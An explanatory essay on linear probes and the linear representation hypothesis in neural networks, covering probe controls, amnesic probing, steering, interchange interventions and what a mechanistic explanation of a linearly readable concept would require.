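# Linear decodability and the missing mechanism: why a readable concept is not yet an explained one

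## What does it mean for a concept to be linearly readable in a network?

A very simple classifier, one that only multiplies and adds, can often detect from an artificial neural network's internal activity whether a concept applies to the input. When this works, the concept is called linearly decodable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that include the sentiment of a film review, the latitude of a place and the state of the board in a game of Othello. These concepts became readable as the networks learned to predict the next word or move, though nobody programmed the networks to make them so. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, now assume that concepts can be read this way when they build their tools. They know far less about how the networks compute these concepts, or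 why training leaves them in linear form.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A vector with two entries can be drawn as a point on paper. A vector with 4,000 entries is a point in 4,000-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, but lengths, angles and flat boundaries follow the same algebra there.

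Most current language models are transformers, and much of the vocabulary for analysing them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, called an embedding. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", whose vector can shift towards the riverbank meaning when "water" and "mud" appear nearby. The MLP processes each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies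 a fixed non-linear function to each resulting number (a common choice turns negative numbers into zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

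Apart from a rescaling step, each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its output through another. If we rotated the whole stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. No individual coordinate is therefore special, so finding a concept in the stream means looking for a direction, a particular mixture of many coordinates.

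### A probe, with numbers

A linear probe is a tool for finding such a mixture. The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* attached linear classifiers to the layers of finished image-recognition networks and trained them "entirely independently of the model itself". The researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, for instance texts that are or are not about cats, and records the activation vector h at one layer and position. The next step is to fit a vector w and a number b so that

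score = w·h + b

comes out positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. All the points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and w stands at right angles to it. The network's own weights stay as they were. If the probe also predicts well on inputs that the researcher held back from the fitting, the concept is linearly decodable at that layer, on that kind of input.

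Here is a made-up case, adapted from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The activation vectors have two entries and there are two concepts, cat and happy. A text about a cat contributes (1, 0) to the vector, a happy text contributes (1, 1), and the contributions add up. Take a cat probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5:

| Text | h | w·h + b |
|---|---|---|
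| neither | (0, 0) | −0.5 |
| cat only | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| happy only | (1, 1) | −0.5 |
| cat and happy | (2, 1) | 0.5 |

The probe gets all four texts right, but its vector, (1, −1), differs from the vector that cats contribute, (1, 0). If the researcher had used (1, 0) as the probe, the happy text with no cat would have scored as high as the cat text, because happiness also raises the first coordinate. The working probe subtracts the second coordinate to cancel happiness's effect on the first.

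Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which the activation vector is a sum of concept vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each concept from that sum. They proved that linear accessibility requires more dimensions. Suppose a network represents m concepts, at most k of which are active on any one input. A suitable non-linear decoder can recover them all exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), whereas linear probes need a number that grows roughly as the square of k. In both cases, m can be far larger than the number of dimensions, which is called superposition.

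### Three things called linear

When researchers say that a concept is "linear" in a network, they may mean that a flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it, which is what a probe tests. They may mean that the concept corresponds to the same vector difference everywhere, so the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman". Or they may mean that adding some vector to the network's activity, which is called steering, changes only that concept in the output. Victor Veitch, in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, remarks that there is no obvious reason in advance why these should be related.

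In the cat example, the vectors meet all three conditions, assuming the later layers use the same two concepts. The probe separates the texts. Being about a cat changes a text's vector by (1, 0), whether or not the text is happy. Adding (1, 0) to the vector of the happy text without a cat gives (2, 1), the vector of a happy text about a cat. Adding the probe's vector instead gives (2, 0), which in this network stands for twice the usual amount of cat and no happiness, so steering with the probe would accidentally remove a second concept.

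Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain this mismatch mathematically. Suppose someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation vector and adjusts the later weights so that the network computes the same function. The cat contribution grows from (1, 0) to (2, 0), while the probe has to shrink from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1) to give the same scores. Software stores both as lists of the same length, but they respond to a change of coordinates in opposite ways, so equating them requires an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another.

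A concept can be separable even when its differences are not parallel. For example, a concept might move the vector from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) in one context and from (−1, −5) to (1, 5) in another. The sign of the first coordinate separates the two classes perfectly, but the differences are (2, 0) and (2, 10). The cosine of the angle between them is about 0.2, whereas parallel vectors would give 1. A probe would classify every example correctly, but no single steering vector would be right in both contexts.

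Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that the three meanings coincide at the end of a language model, given a suitable rule for measuring angles. The end is special because the unembedding already has the form of a probe. If h is the final vector and u(queen) and u(king) are the unembedding's vectors for those two words, then the logarithm of the ratio of queen's probability to king's equals h·(u(queen) − u(king)), which is linear in h. The proof does not cover the intermediate layers, as Lee and colleagues point out, and those are the layers where experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure.

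### The hypothesis and its history

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its modern history begins with word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that the vector from "apples" to "apple" was nearly the same as the vector from "cars" to "car". They then wrote 8,000 grammatical puzzles such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", computed better − good + rough, and chose the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. Their largest vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing. In the most famous example, king − man + woman gave a vector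 very close to the one for queen.

Alain and Bengio extended the idea from word lists to the inner layers of deep networks, where they found that the object in a picture became easier to read linearly as depth increased. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized the phrase in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They called a representation linear if every feature (their word for a concept) has its own direction W, so that the activation vector is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … in which each x gives the strength of one feature. They added that the features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, is linear. The hypothesis therefore describes the format in which a network stores a result and leaves open how the network computed it.

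Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Much of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear method and does not test it.

Those papers often state their assumption vaguely. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the claim, in which some or many of the features that a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because linear examples, however many, don't show what the remaining features look like. There are also apparent counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the days of the week are represented in a circle. Whether a circle counts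 against the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, admitted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its wording had conflated the idea that each feature has one dimension with the idea that features add and scale as vectors do. Olah now cares mainly about adding and scaling, which a feature with several dimensions can satisfy.

The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a nonlinear concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues argue that a claim becomes testable only when it names a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. Their version is, in essence, that for this model and layer there exist a matrix W and a vector b such that Wh + b predicts the concept, on inputs from this distribution, with an average error below a stated tolerance.

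Whether a concept is linearly readable can depend on the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. A result for one model need not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture. Sentiment is easiest to read in the middle layers of language models and harder to read towards the end. In a small transformer trained on records of Othello games, probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99% on the same boards. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The claim "gender is linear in language models" is therefore too vague to be useful unless it specifies whether "gender" refers to word pairs like king and queen or, say, the assumptions a model makes about nurses.

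Even a claim that names the model, layer, concept and data establishes only that the concept can be read. It does not establish that the rest of the network relies on the concept, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses the two. Establishing both would still not explain where the direction came from. Smith asks how far "with an Arabic feature" answers the question of how a network recognises Arabic, and replies that this answer gives some information about the format but defers the explanation. A feature that merely checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet would be very different from one that responds to grammar, yet a probe might read both equally well. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why the linear form appears for some combinations of model, layer, concept and data but not for others.

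So there are four questions to ask about any concept that someone reports finding in a network:

- Is it linearly decodable, at this layer and on these inputs?
- Is it in causal use, meaning that later layers rely on it and changing it changes the output accordingly?
- What is the inference-time mechanism, the steps by which the weights turn an input into this representation?
- What is its training-time origin: why did the data, the objective, the architecture and the optimiser lead to weights that put the concept in this form?

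## What do a successful probe and a successful intervention show?

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes to read word classes, semantic roles, sentence length and many other properties from language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but warn that care is needed in drawing conclusions from its presence. Each finding rests on a probe's accuracy, which can be high for several uninteresting reasons.

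### Perfect accuracy for free

Suppose the activation vectors have d entries and a researcher labels d + 1 of them. The probe has d weights and a bias, so d + 1 numbers to adjust. Demanding a score of exactly +1 on every text labelled "yes" and −1 on every text labelled "no" gives one linear equation per text:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, d + 1

That makes d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning here that they don't all lie on one flat surface (in two dimensions, a line), the equations have exactly one solution for any choice of labels. In two dimensions, a line can therefore split any three such points in any way. This is not always possible with four points. If each pair of opposite corners of a square has its own label, no line separates the two classes.

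In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can classify any 4,097 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical datasets often have concept labels for only a few hundred samples. With so few samples, a probe on a wide layer is almost guaranteed a perfect training score, regardless of what the network represents.

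A probe can fit coin-toss labels on its training texts, but its accuracy falls to 50% on held-out texts because the new labels are unrelated to the fitted weights. If a probe beats chance on held-out texts, some regularity connects the vectors to the labels beyond the training examples. That regularity might still come from the vocabulary, the network's architecture or how the dataset was compiled.

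### Random labels and random networks

Vocabulary is the easiest of these to overlook, because new sentences mostly reuse old words. A probe that identifies each word and has memorised its usual label will do well on held-out sentences without using anything the network has computed about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise labels in this way. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in English grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them.

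A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the larger one did almost as well on the random tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from its score. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the larger probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

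Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, and a probe can label many words correctly from their identity alone.

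*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language and that the best possible model for it is a pure memoriser. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that the network contributes nothing when the labels are random. If that were right, the control score would stay the same when the probe reads a network with random weights, but it dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from a trained network's vectors, which makes selectivity more useful as a warning than as a measurement of the probe.

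Probing a network with random weights is also a useful control for the real concept. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activation vectors. The activations therefore still contain all the information in the text, and probes on untrained networks can score high. If a probe scores clearly higher on the trained network than on its untrained copy, the architecture alone cannot explain the score. Training made the concept easier to read, though perhaps only by making a few telltale words stand out.

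### Floors and ceilings

To check for telltale words, a researcher can leave the network out altogether and predict the concept from simple features of the input. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a scale for probe scores around this idea. The scores are mostly R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for: 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Let T be the quantity the probe predicts, I the full input and O some restricted description of it, such as counts of letter sequences. Then

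floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

The term E[Var(T | O)] is the average uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows O. The floor is therefore the best R² that anyone could reach from the restricted description, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could reach from the whole input. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the network computed the activation vector from that same input. Garg calls the distance between the two the headroom, and reports which part of it the probe recovers:

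U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes that predict where a place is, or when a person lived or a work appeared, from the activations of the language model Llama-2 at the end of the name. The floor comes from predictors trained on sequences of two to four characters in the name. Nobody can easily compute the ceiling here, since it depends on how much the name would reveal to someone with unlimited knowledge, so Garg set it to 1. For the 70-billion-parameter model:

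| What the probe predicts | Floor from spelling | Probe's R² | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Predicting the location of places around the world from the spelling of their names alone scores 0.61, which would have looked like a respectable probe result, but the probe scores well above that. Within New York City, the probe hardly improves on spelling, and the 7-billion-parameter model's probe scored 0.22, below the score from spelling alone. Names there often contain a borough or a number, so these scores cannot show that the model has a map of the city.

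Other published claims divided in a similar way. On two datasets that compare numbers, probes for whether a statement is true added almost nothing to wording alone, which gave 97 to 99% accuracy. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes reached 97%, while wording alone fell to 49%, chance level. Wording alone predicted a user's age, gender, education or social class from a conversation with 92 to 98% accuracy, about as well as the probes did. Those conversations were role-play written to reveal the attribute, so they could not have settled whether the probes detect anything beyond wording. For Othello, the conclusion depends on how the researcher labels the discs.

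The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ between studies. The model does not receive this quantity as an input, and the floor for it is zero. A probe for it scored 0.64 on familiar data and 0.34 on noisier data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, because the noisier studies contained less information about it. The probe recovered 84% of what was available in the familiar data and 85% in the noisier data, so its lower score does not show that the representation broke down.

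U depends on where the floor and ceiling are set. A stronger text-only predictor would raise the floor and lower U, and a ceiling set too high makes U too small. Garg treats U as approximate for language models. A score well above the floor shows that the model added something, but this could be a fact it memorised in training or the result of a calculation on the input.

### Readable but unused

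A network can also carry information that its later layers don't use. Rane and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of skin lesions, none of which contained a particular microscope-lens artifact. They then added the artifact to melanoma pictures in the test data, raising the correlation between artifact and melanoma in steps from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier couldn't have learned to rely on an artifact it had never seen. Yet the artifact's importance score, derived from a linear probe, rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total across all the concepts tested. The network's vectors carry a melanoma signal, and in this test set melanoma predicts the artifact. With a method that counted only the variation in each concept that the other concepts didn't explain, the artifact's share was below 1%.

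Researchers test whether later layers rely on a concept by intervening, which means changing the activation vector while the network is running and observing the output. They can remove the concept's direction from the vector, add more of it, or replace its value with the value from another input.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed concepts from BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to read a concept such as part of speech from BERT's final vectors, then projected every vector onto the space at right angles to the classifier's weights, which removed what the classifier had found. They repeated both steps on the resulting vectors until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. Since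 deleting any directions may harm BERT's predictions, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
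| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not make the word-prediction layer less accurate. A probe could read part of speech about as easily, and removing it lowered the layer's accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word prediction suffered when the property was removed.

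The null result applies only to the very end of the network, and an earlier layer may already have used phrase boundaries. It also comes from runs in which the input included the word BERT was supposed to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion, which lowered it to 57.5%. The last row of the table is hard to interpret because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions breaks the model.

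Removing one concept can also remove others. In the earlier two-dimensional example, cats contribute (1, 0), happiness contributes (1, 1), and the cat probe is (1, −1). Projecting that probe away leaves only the direction (1, 1), along which the four kinds of text (neither, cat, happy, both) sit at positions proportional to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A threshold at 0.25 still classifies three of the four kinds correctly as cat or not cat, so the procedure would remove this direction too, leaving no directions at all and erasing happiness along with cats. Elazar and colleagues checked whether removal had damaged other information by giving the true label back to the prediction layer and retraining it. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations.

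### Adding and swapping

Steering tests whether adding a direction makes the concept appear in the output. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. One of the directions corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its strength, the model's answers drifted to the bridge. Steering and probing tend to work best at the same layers. In one 28-layer model, both were most effective at the 15th layer for concepts such as truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy.

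Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that they rely on it for ordinary text, because a strong push can give the vector a value that no ordinary text would produce. Swapping is more conservative, since the new value comes from a real input.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) carried out such a swap in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified which attention heads do this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name.

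Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8. They took pairs of sentences, A and B, that differed only in the order of the two names. For a direction v of length 1, they replaced B's component along v with A's:

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts v by gradient descent until the swap changes the output as intended. Normally the model favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. Swapping this single number made it pick the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Replacing the entire residual stream at that position did so in only 54.8%, perhaps because the search had optimised v for this effect. So the researchers also computed a direction without using the output, by finding the change to the vector that would most shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. Swapping along that direction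 flipped 45.1% of the predictions. Together with the earlier tracing of the heads, these results are good evidence that GPT-2 Small stores the order of the names along a line and uses it.

### Effects through dormant pathways

The same paper shows how a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues constructed a network with a single input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

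The output always equals x, which reaches it through the third unit. The first unit also holds x, but nothing downstream uses it. The second unit would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

Now take an input of 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and swap in the value from an input of 5, where h = (5, 0, 5), along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The formula above adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. A researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input to the output. In fact the third unit, which does carry it, still holds a 1. The swap used the variation in the unread first unit to switch on the dormant second one. (Steering along the second unit would also change the output, although the network never uses that unit on any input.)

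The same effect can occur in GPT-2 Small. Inside each MLP, a matrix converts 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues ran the search inside the layer-8 MLP, which had contributed little in Wang's analysis. They still found a direction along which swapping removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas swapping the whole MLP's activity slightly increased that preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, the 46.7% shrank to 13.5%. The ignored part had no effect on its own, so the full effect requires both parts, as in the toy network.

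Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the MLP in a real model stores the name order twice, in two places whose effects cancel, and that the swap merely disturbs one of them. Their results suggest that such a cancelling pair would exist in nearly every MLP between two parts of a network that communicate. They concede that the mathematics allows this description, and they show that rotating the hidden layer of their toy network makes the "illusory" direction the genuine one. In a transformer, however, that rotation would also have to mix the activity of separate components.

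Swapping is still usable despite this objection, but it needs an extra test. A researcher can remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, then repeat the swap. In the corresponding test on the residual-stream direction, the swap's effect hardly weakened, and the model still picked the wrong name in 63.1% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion than swaps inside an MLP.

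### When the map can be anything

Researchers often use swapping experiments to support the broader claim that a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a theory of such claims as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and a map that translates activation vectors into values of those variables. The researcher then sets a variable to its value from another input, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The fraction of swaps on which they agree is called interchange intervention accuracy. In the GPT-2 experiment, the variable was the order of the names and the map was a projection onto one direction.

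The theory doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce. The test then can't show which algorithm the network uses. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that different inputs always produce different vectors at every layer, that each layer has some vector leading to each possible output, that the network has enough layers and units to line up with the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task. Roughly, a complex enough map can identify the input from its vector, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and, after a swap, choose a vector that yields the required output, so the test can succeed even if the network doesn't compute those variables.

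They also showed that such maps can be learned. They used Pythia language models, which come with saved copies from different stages of training, and the task was again to complete a sentence with the right name. With an eight-layer non-linear map, a model with 410 million parameters matched the proposed algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, when its weights were random and it could not do the task. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

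The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but the method then assumes linearity. A successful linear swap is evidence that a network uses a certain direction, but it doesn't justify looking only for directions. If the swap fails, the variable may be absent or stored in some other form.

As another defence, Sutter and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Their own results weaken this defence, since their learned maps did well on held-out examples. But in a smaller experiment with a network that compares pairs of vectors, an algorithm that copies the first vector and computes everything else in one step stayed near 50% under every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the non-linear map.

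A flexible probe can learn the task itself, and so can a flexible map used in an intervention, so interventions need the same controls as probes. A linear swap that works in a trained network and fails in an untrained copy is much better evidence than a high score alone.

### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues divide claims about linear representation into two kinds. A claim about *formation* concerns the path from the input to the activation vector, and a probe gives evidence about it. A claim about *use* concerns the path from the vector to the output, and a swap gives evidence about it. For a claim about use to hold, changing the represented value must change the output as it would if the concept itself had been different.

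The definition given earlier requires only that some linear readout of the vector predict the concept closely enough, which is less than the word "formation" implies. Any process that produced the same vectors would meet this requirement, just as the two ways of recognising Arabic could satisfy the same probe.

An intervention would not tell such processes apart either. Makelov and colleagues overwrote the name-order signal in GPT-2 Small after layer 8, then measured only what happened in the layers above. The swap would have had the same effect if different heads had written the signal, or if a researcher had set it by hand. The evidence that heads in layers 7 and 8 write it came from Wang's analysis of the individual heads.

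## What would a mechanistic explanation of a linear representation contain?

Two networks can compute the same concept in different ways, and a linear probe can still decode it perfectly from both. The smallest example uses exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. No linear probe can read it from the bits themselves. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would have to output negative numbers for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive numbers for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the two negative outputs would add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so would the two positive ones, so the same sum would have to be both negative and positive.

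A hidden layer of two units solves the problem, provided each unit applies ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Here are two ways to do it:

Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

| Input | A's hidden units | A's output | B's hidden units | B's output |
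|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |

Network A adds up the bits and corrects the total when it exceeds 1. Network B measures how far apart the bits are. A linear probe on the hidden units classifies all four valid inputs correctly in both networks. Changing the output wouldn't distinguish them either, because any later layer would receive the same numbers from both. Their outputs differ only on the last two rows, which a dataset of bits does not contain.

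Probing for other concepts helps a little. In A, the second hidden unit is 1 only when both bits are 1, so a probe can read "both" from it. In B, no probe of any kind can, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden vector. A researcher could use this difference to rule out B's method for network A, but would first have to think of B's method.

The ambiguity also occurs outside toy networks. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that any ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies a different linear map, plus a constant, in each. A's output forms a ridge along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and B's forms a valley along x₁ = x₂. The four data points lie on both surfaces.

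### Parts, activities and organisation

The philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) drops the requirement of regularity, so a process that works only once can count as a mechanism. In network A, the parts are the two hidden units, and their activities are adding and clipping. The organisation is the wiring, in which both units receive the same sum but have different thresholds and output weights of opposite sign. If we swapped the two output weights, the same parts would no longer compute exclusive-or.

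The entry contrasts mechanistic explanations with phenomenal models, which describe a system's inputs and outputs but leave out the causal structure in between. The gas law states that a balloon expands when heated, while the kinetic theory explains that this happens because the gas molecules move faster and hit the skin harder. "This layer has a linear exclusive-or feature" is closer to the gas law. In a mechanistic explanation, the variables have to correspond to parts of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations between those parts. *Mechanisms in Science* adds that critics often misread this as requiring every detail, when it requires only some.

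*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly describes the goal of interpretability as finding out how a network's machinery computes hidden representations from inputs, computes further with those, and arrives at an output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. B's formula is a behaviourally faithful explanation of network A on the four inputs, but not an explanatorily faithful one.

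They also borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A and B have the same goal but use different algorithms. A neural network's implementation is matrix multiplication, which we already know completely, so printing out all the weights would explain nothing new.

### Does probing count as mechanistic interpretability?

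By these standards, a probe identifies something that needs a mechanistic explanation. Yet many researchers classify probing as "mechanistic interpretability", though this classification is disputed.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit Chris Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. They found that people now use the term in four senses. The narrowest requires research to discover causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through intermediate representations, so describing the geometry of activations or correlating them with labels is not enough. A broader sense covers any work on a model's internals. The other two are cultural and refer to either the output of a particular research community or the whole field of interpretability.

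A commenter on the LessWrong post *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023* wrote that if people really apply the term "mech interp" to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, "that seems perverse". The post defends the wider meaning. According to the post, the term now covers any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand, explain or predict behaviour, and the original project of reverse engineering is now called "ambitious mech interp". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that mechanistic researchers adopted probing, which is older than their field, and now often class it as one of their methods. There is a practical case for the wider meaning, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its insides.

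Barez and colleagues hold that a plain probe only identifies what is decodable, but that it can become mechanistic when researchers use the direction it found to intervene on the model. This rule is sensible for claims about causal use but too weak for claims about how a network computes a concept, because networks A and B would both pass.

A stricter definition, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say few have adopted, requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude even induction heads, the attention heads that continue "ABABA" with "B" by retrieving the token that followed an earlier A, because a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model detects the repeating pattern and turns the retrieved token into a prediction. Explaining a linear representation requires only the part of the path from the input to the activation vector.

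### How it works and how it came about

*Mechanisms in Science* distinguishes etiological explanations, which give a phenomenon's causal history, from constitutive explanations, which give its internal structure. For example, a balloon expands because someone heated it (etiological) and because the gas molecules inside hit the skin harder (constitutive). Similarly, a linear representation has an origin in training and a mechanism at inference, and either can be known without the other.

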